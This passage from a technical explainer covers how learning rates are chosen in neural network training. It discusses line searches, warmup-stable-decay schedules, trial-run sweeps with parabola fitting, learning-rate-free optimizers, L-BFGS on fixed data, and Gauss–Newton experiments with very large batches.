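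The search must be able to take very large steps. The theorems assume that the step size has no upper limit, and the experiments start from a trial step of 10⁴ or 10⁸. On the exponential loss, a limit of 10, as in the 2019 experiments with the stochastic Armijo search, would start to restrict the steps once the loss fell below about 0.16. For mini-batches, the guarantees assume interpolation.

Deep networks in full-batch training behave differently because their sharpness tends to rise as the loss falls, and the step size influences how far it rises. Even two-layer networks show some of this. *Why Line Search when you can Plane Search?* (2024) compared gradient descent at an essentially fixed step size with a precise line search. The fixed steps were typically too short on linear models. On two-layer networks they were often about as long as the search's, and training with them was often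 not much worse and sometimes better. The paper's explanation is that the network's curvature adapts to the step size. A precise search did speed up training when it chose both the step size and the momentum at every iteration, which fits the result for quadratics without noise.

An exact search can also match a fixed rate over a short run. Shulgin, Laing and colleagues (2026), in *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update*, used exact line search to compare search directions without tuning a learning rate for each. For ordinary gradient descent on a fully connected network, with a small subset of CIFAR-10 as the full batch, the search matched or slightly beat the best fixed rate over 100 iterations. A run this short may end before rising sharpness has shortened the steps much. Roulet and colleagues (2024) also found that a line search could lead early and stall later.

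## How are step sizes chosen in practice, and where are line searches still used?

Developers of large language models usually fix the shape of the learning-rate schedule in advance and choose its peak by comparing short trial runs. This is also a search over one variable, but each evaluation is a training run instead of a single step. Line searches are still used where the loss function stays the same between evaluations, as when L-BFGS trains a network on a small fixed dataset, or changes very little, as in experiments with very large batches.

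### The schedule

In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises to its peak over a short warmup, stays there for most of the run, and falls near the end. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, call it the industry standard for large-scale pretraining, and Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MALT*, describe it as widely adopted for language models. In the older cosine schedule, the learning rate starts to fall right after warmup, so developers must choose the length of the run in advance. With a stable phase, they can start the decay whenever they want to end the run.

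In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the learning rate rose for 1,000 steps and then stayed constant until the model had seen 500 billion tokens, which is about 125,000 steps. It then fell to 10% of the peak over another 100 billion tokens. The learning rate followed a similar schedule in the best run of the previous section's noisy quadratic example.

### Trial runs

Developers still have to choose the peak learning rate. *KORMo* (2025) describes how this was done for a Korean–English model with 10.8 billion parameters. The developers trained the full-size model for 2,000 steps at each of eight learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.003, using a random sample of the pretraining data. The highest rate lowered the loss quickly at first but soon made it oscillate, while the lowest was stable but too slow. Rates of 0.0007 and 0.0009 were both fast and stable, and the developers chose 0.0007 because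 it gave the lowest loss throughout.

Each trial processed about 8.4 billion tokens in batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The eight trials used 67 billion tokens, about 2.4% of the 2.8 trillion in the full run. By comparison, the stochastic Armijo search adds about one forward pass to every step. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this raises the computation for the whole run by about a third.

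But a short trial may favor too high a rate. Zhou and colleagues found that the best constant rate falls as training data grows, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.35. The full KORMo run has about 330 times as much data as one trial, so by this rule its best rate would be nearly eight times lower than the trial's. That figure is only a rough guide because the exponent comes from a different kind of network.

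### Fitting a parabola to whole runs

A grid search can only select a learning rate that is on the grid. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) refined the estimate by fitting a curve. To compare older and newer language-model designs fairly, the study needed a good learning rate for each design at each size. Its models were small, with at most 29 million parameters.

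For each design and size, they trained at eight rates, each about 1.8 times the one before. Each trial used 5% of the recommended number of training tokens for a model of that size. They then fitted

J(η) = a·(ln η)² + b·ln η + c

to the final validation losses, where η is the learning rate, and took the lowest point of the parabola, at ln η = −b/(2a), as the best rate. This is the method of the parabolic line search, with a whole training run in place of each loss evaluation.

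Suppose three neighboring rates on this grid give the following losses.

| Learning rate | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 0.00056 | 3.02 |
| 0.001 | 3.00 |
| 0.00178 | 3.06 |

The parabola through these points has its minimum at a learning rate of about 0.00087. The loss rises more steeply on the right, so the estimate lies to the left of the best grid point.

The formula fails for losses such as 3.00, 3.05 and 3.02, because the parabola opens downward and its turning point is a maximum. It is also unreliable if the losses are still falling at the edge of the grid, because the estimated minimum can lie far outside the tested range. In both cases, Gundlach and colleagues use the best rate they tried. The parabolic line search has similar safeguards.

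### Does the final loss have a single minimum?

Both methods assume that J, the final loss as a function of the learning rate, has one minimum. In the KORMo developers' grid, the rates on either side of the best one were 0.0005 and 0.0009. If J is unimodal, the optimum lies between those two, but otherwise a better rate could lie in any gap in the grid.

For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the assumption can be proved. If the loss has curvatures λᵢ and the parameters start at distances xᵢ from the minimum, the excess loss after T steps is

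J(η) = ½ · (sum of λᵢ·xᵢ²·(1 − ηλᵢ)^(2T)).

Each term is an even power of a linear function of η, so each term and their sum are convex. Plotting J against the logarithm of η stretches the axis but does not create new minima.

The best learning rate for a whole run can differ from the best rate for a single step. Take two parameters with curvatures 10 and 1, each starting at a distance of 1 from the minimum. The best rate for a single step is 0.101, and using it for ten steps reduces the loss from 5.5 to 0.06. The best constant rate for ten steps is about 0.165, which reduces it to 0.015. Tuning over the whole run therefore selects the larger rate even though it gives a higher loss after one step, much as overshooting steps beat exact ones in full-batch training.

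The proof does not cover neural networks, whose curvature changes in response to the learning rate. But the assumption is more plausible for whole runs than for single lines, because each mini-batch affects only one of a run's thousands of steps and much of the noise averages out in the final loss. Gundlach and colleagues also measured every final loss on the same 500,000 validation tokens, so an unusually hard validation set raises all the losses and barely affects the comparison. Random differences between runs remain and can be large near the highest usable rate, where some runs diverge.

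Zhou and colleagues studied the shape of the curve on larger models. They trained mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, at four sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size at seven learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.002, using 120 billion tokens per run. They describe the curves as approximately invex. A smooth function is invex if every point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. In one variable, such a function has no false minima but can have a flat bottom, which matches the looser definition of unimodality from the first section.

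They therefore also fitted a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate. Seven points can show a broad valley but would miss a narrow second dip, so the measured curves can support the parabola only at the scale of the grid.

Zhou and colleagues used the minima of these parabolas to derive a rule for the best learning rate at any model size and amount of data. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. The rule fits their estimated optimal rates with R² ≈ 0.96, and they used it to set the learning rate for models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

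Both models scored higher on knowledge tests than models whose settings came from μTransfer, a widely used set of rules for adapting a small model's best settings to a larger model. After the final decay, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51% on MMLU, an English knowledge test, and the μTransfer version scored 42.23%.

The search's 28 trial runs used about nine tenths as much computation as training the 12-billion-parameter model once, if computation is roughly measured as parameters times tokens. That effort is worthwhile only if developers can reuse the rule for larger models or several projects.

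### Optimizers that set their own learning rate

Learning-rate-free optimizers try to avoid both trial runs and line searches. Many, like the D-Adaptation method that McGuinness examined, estimate the distance R from the starting parameters to the solution. For a convex loss whose gradients are never longer than G, a good constant learning rate for T steps is

η = R/(G·√T).

Prodigy, the successor to D-Adaptation, corrects how D-Adaptation combines gradients from different stages of training. Both usually start with an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for R and then raise the estimate. A related method, MoMo, reduces to the Polyak step size when used without momentum or gradient rescaling.

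Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested seven methods of this kind on eight tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training speed. The tasks included image classification, speech recognition and translation. With the published default settings, only one method reached the target accuracy on any task, and it did so on just one. On translation, Prodigy scored 0.57 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against a target of 30.85.

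Kasimbeg and colleagues then tried 200 combinations of the remaining settings, such as momentum and weight decay, and looked for ones that worked on all tasks. They did the same for AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, and for NadamW, a variant with Nesterov momentum. For these two, they also had to search for a learning rate.

| Method | AlgoPerf score | Targets reached, out of 8 |
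|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.498 | 4 |
| NadamW | 0.480 | 5 |
| Prodigy | 0.477 | 5 |
| Mechanic, a learning-rate-free method that wraps another optimizer | 0.469 | 4 |

The score measures how quickly a method reaches targets compared with the other methods in the test. Removing the learning rate from the hyperparameter search gave Prodigy and Mechanic no measurable advantage. Both still used a warmup and decay schedule whose length someone had to choose. The same eight tasks were used for both tuning and testing, so the scores may overstate how well the methods would do on new tasks.

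Removing the learning-rate schedule may matter more than removing the base learning rate. Schedule-Free Adam keeps a base learning rate but replaces the decay with an average of the parameters over training. It won AlgoPerf's competition for methods that must use one setting for every task. In Kasimbeg and colleagues' comparison, it reached seven of the eight targets.

Schedule-free AdamW had weaker results on language models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers by training about 2,900 models. On a model with 124 million parameters, schedule-free AdamW generally did worse than ordinary AdamW, although it did better in the shortest small-batch runs. The two benchmarks measure different things. Semenov and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully for the task, which removes much of the benefit of a method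 that works without tuning.

Prodigy also trailed AdamW with batches of 16,000 tokens, but it roughly matched AdamW with batches of 131,000. With its default settings and a standard schedule, its learning rate peaked close to AdamW's tuned value. None of the 11 optimizers in this comparison uses a line search.

Learning-rate-free methods serve the same purpose as line searches but take less compute. Kasimbeg and colleagues measured about 10% more time per step for them than for AdamW. Unlike a line search, these methods can't reject a bad step.

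### L-BFGS on fixed data

L-BFGS is a classical optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps. For each step, it stores the change in the parameters, s, and the change in the gradient, y. It uses the most recent pairs to build a search direction that moves the parameters further where the curvature is low and less far where it is high.

The method needs y · s to be positive, which means that the slope increased along the step. A Wolfe search guarantees this. If the step is s = αd, then

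y · s = α·(F′(α) − F′(0)),

and the curvature condition F′(α) ≥ c₂·F′(0) makes this at least α(1 − c₂)·|F′(0)|, which is positive. L-BFGS therefore relies on the line search for a usable curvature estimate as well as for the step size.

Both guarantees require a fixed loss. Suppose the true curvature is 1, the step is 0.1, and each slope is measured on a new mini-batch, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The true change in slope is 0.1, but the noise in the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.42. The curvature estimate is then typically off by about 4, and it has the wrong sign 41% of the time.

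PyTorch includes L-BFGS with an optional strong Wolfe search, which uses the textbook constants c₁ = 10⁻⁴ and c₂ = 0.9. The L-BFGS in Optax, a library of optimizers for the JAX framework, runs a similar search by default. In PyTorch, the user supplies the function that recomputes the loss and is responsible for using the same data each time.

Memory also limits L-BFGS to fairly small models. PyTorch keeps up to 100 pairs of s and y by default, which is 200 numbers per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that would take 56 TB at four bytes per number. Optax keeps 10 pairs by default, which would still take 5.6 TB.

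Line searches suit physics-informed neural networks well. These networks learn to solve a differential equation, and the loss measures how badly their output violates the equation at a set of points. The points can stay the same throughout training, so the loss is deterministic and using the full batch is practical. Maziar Raissi and colleagues, who popularized the approach in 2019, trained a network with 3,021 parameters using the quasi-Newton method L-BFGS on about 10,000 points. If the program draws new points between evaluations, the search has the same problem as with mini-batches. Researchers have also trained such networks without a line search, using SOAP, a newer alternative to L-BFGS that rescales each matrix of gradients using estimated curvature.

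### Language models with very large batches

Line searches have also helped in experiments on language models. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested the Gauss–Newton method on models with 45 and 150 million parameters to see how few steps training could take if the optimizer used much fuller curvature information.

At each step, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. Muon approximately minimizes this simplified loss over many small batches. The search direction d points from the current parameters to the resulting ones. The simplified loss is lowest at about α = 1, but the real loss may behave differently that far from the current parameters, so the line search computes the real loss at α = 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 and uses the α with the lowest loss.

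Abreu and colleagues found this search "essential for stable convergence". It does not rely on unimodality, because it tries all five step sizes and never discards part of an interval. It can only shorten the proposed step, so it works as a safety check on the approximation. A variant that kept the exact loss function on the linear model did not need a line search, which suggests that the quadratic approximation of the loss made some steps too long.

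The main comparison used batches large enough that making them larger would no longer save steps.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps to a validation loss of 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 |
| Gauss–Newton, each layer separately | 120 million | 78 |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 |

The version that treats each layer separately needed smaller steps to remain stable, so its line search tried ten step sizes, down to 0.04.

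A batch of 240 million tokens contains about 234,000 sequences. If the average loss varies between sequences by about 0.5, the noise in the batch loss is about 0.001. A loss measured on that much data is close to deterministic, which makes comparisons between step sizes reliable.

The 54 steps used about 13 billion tokens. AdamW, with batches of 1.2 million tokens, reached a slightly higher loss of 3.4 using 3 billion. The Gauss–Newton runs reduced the number of steps but not the amount of data. Taking fewer steps helps developers who have enough GPUs to process a huge batch in parallel, but Abreu and colleagues present their method as a target for optimizers that need less computation, rather than as a practical optimizer.

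Even with the line search, Abreu and colleagues had to test several learning rates for the Muon optimizer used inside each Gauss–Newton step, along with different schedules and amounts of weight decay.
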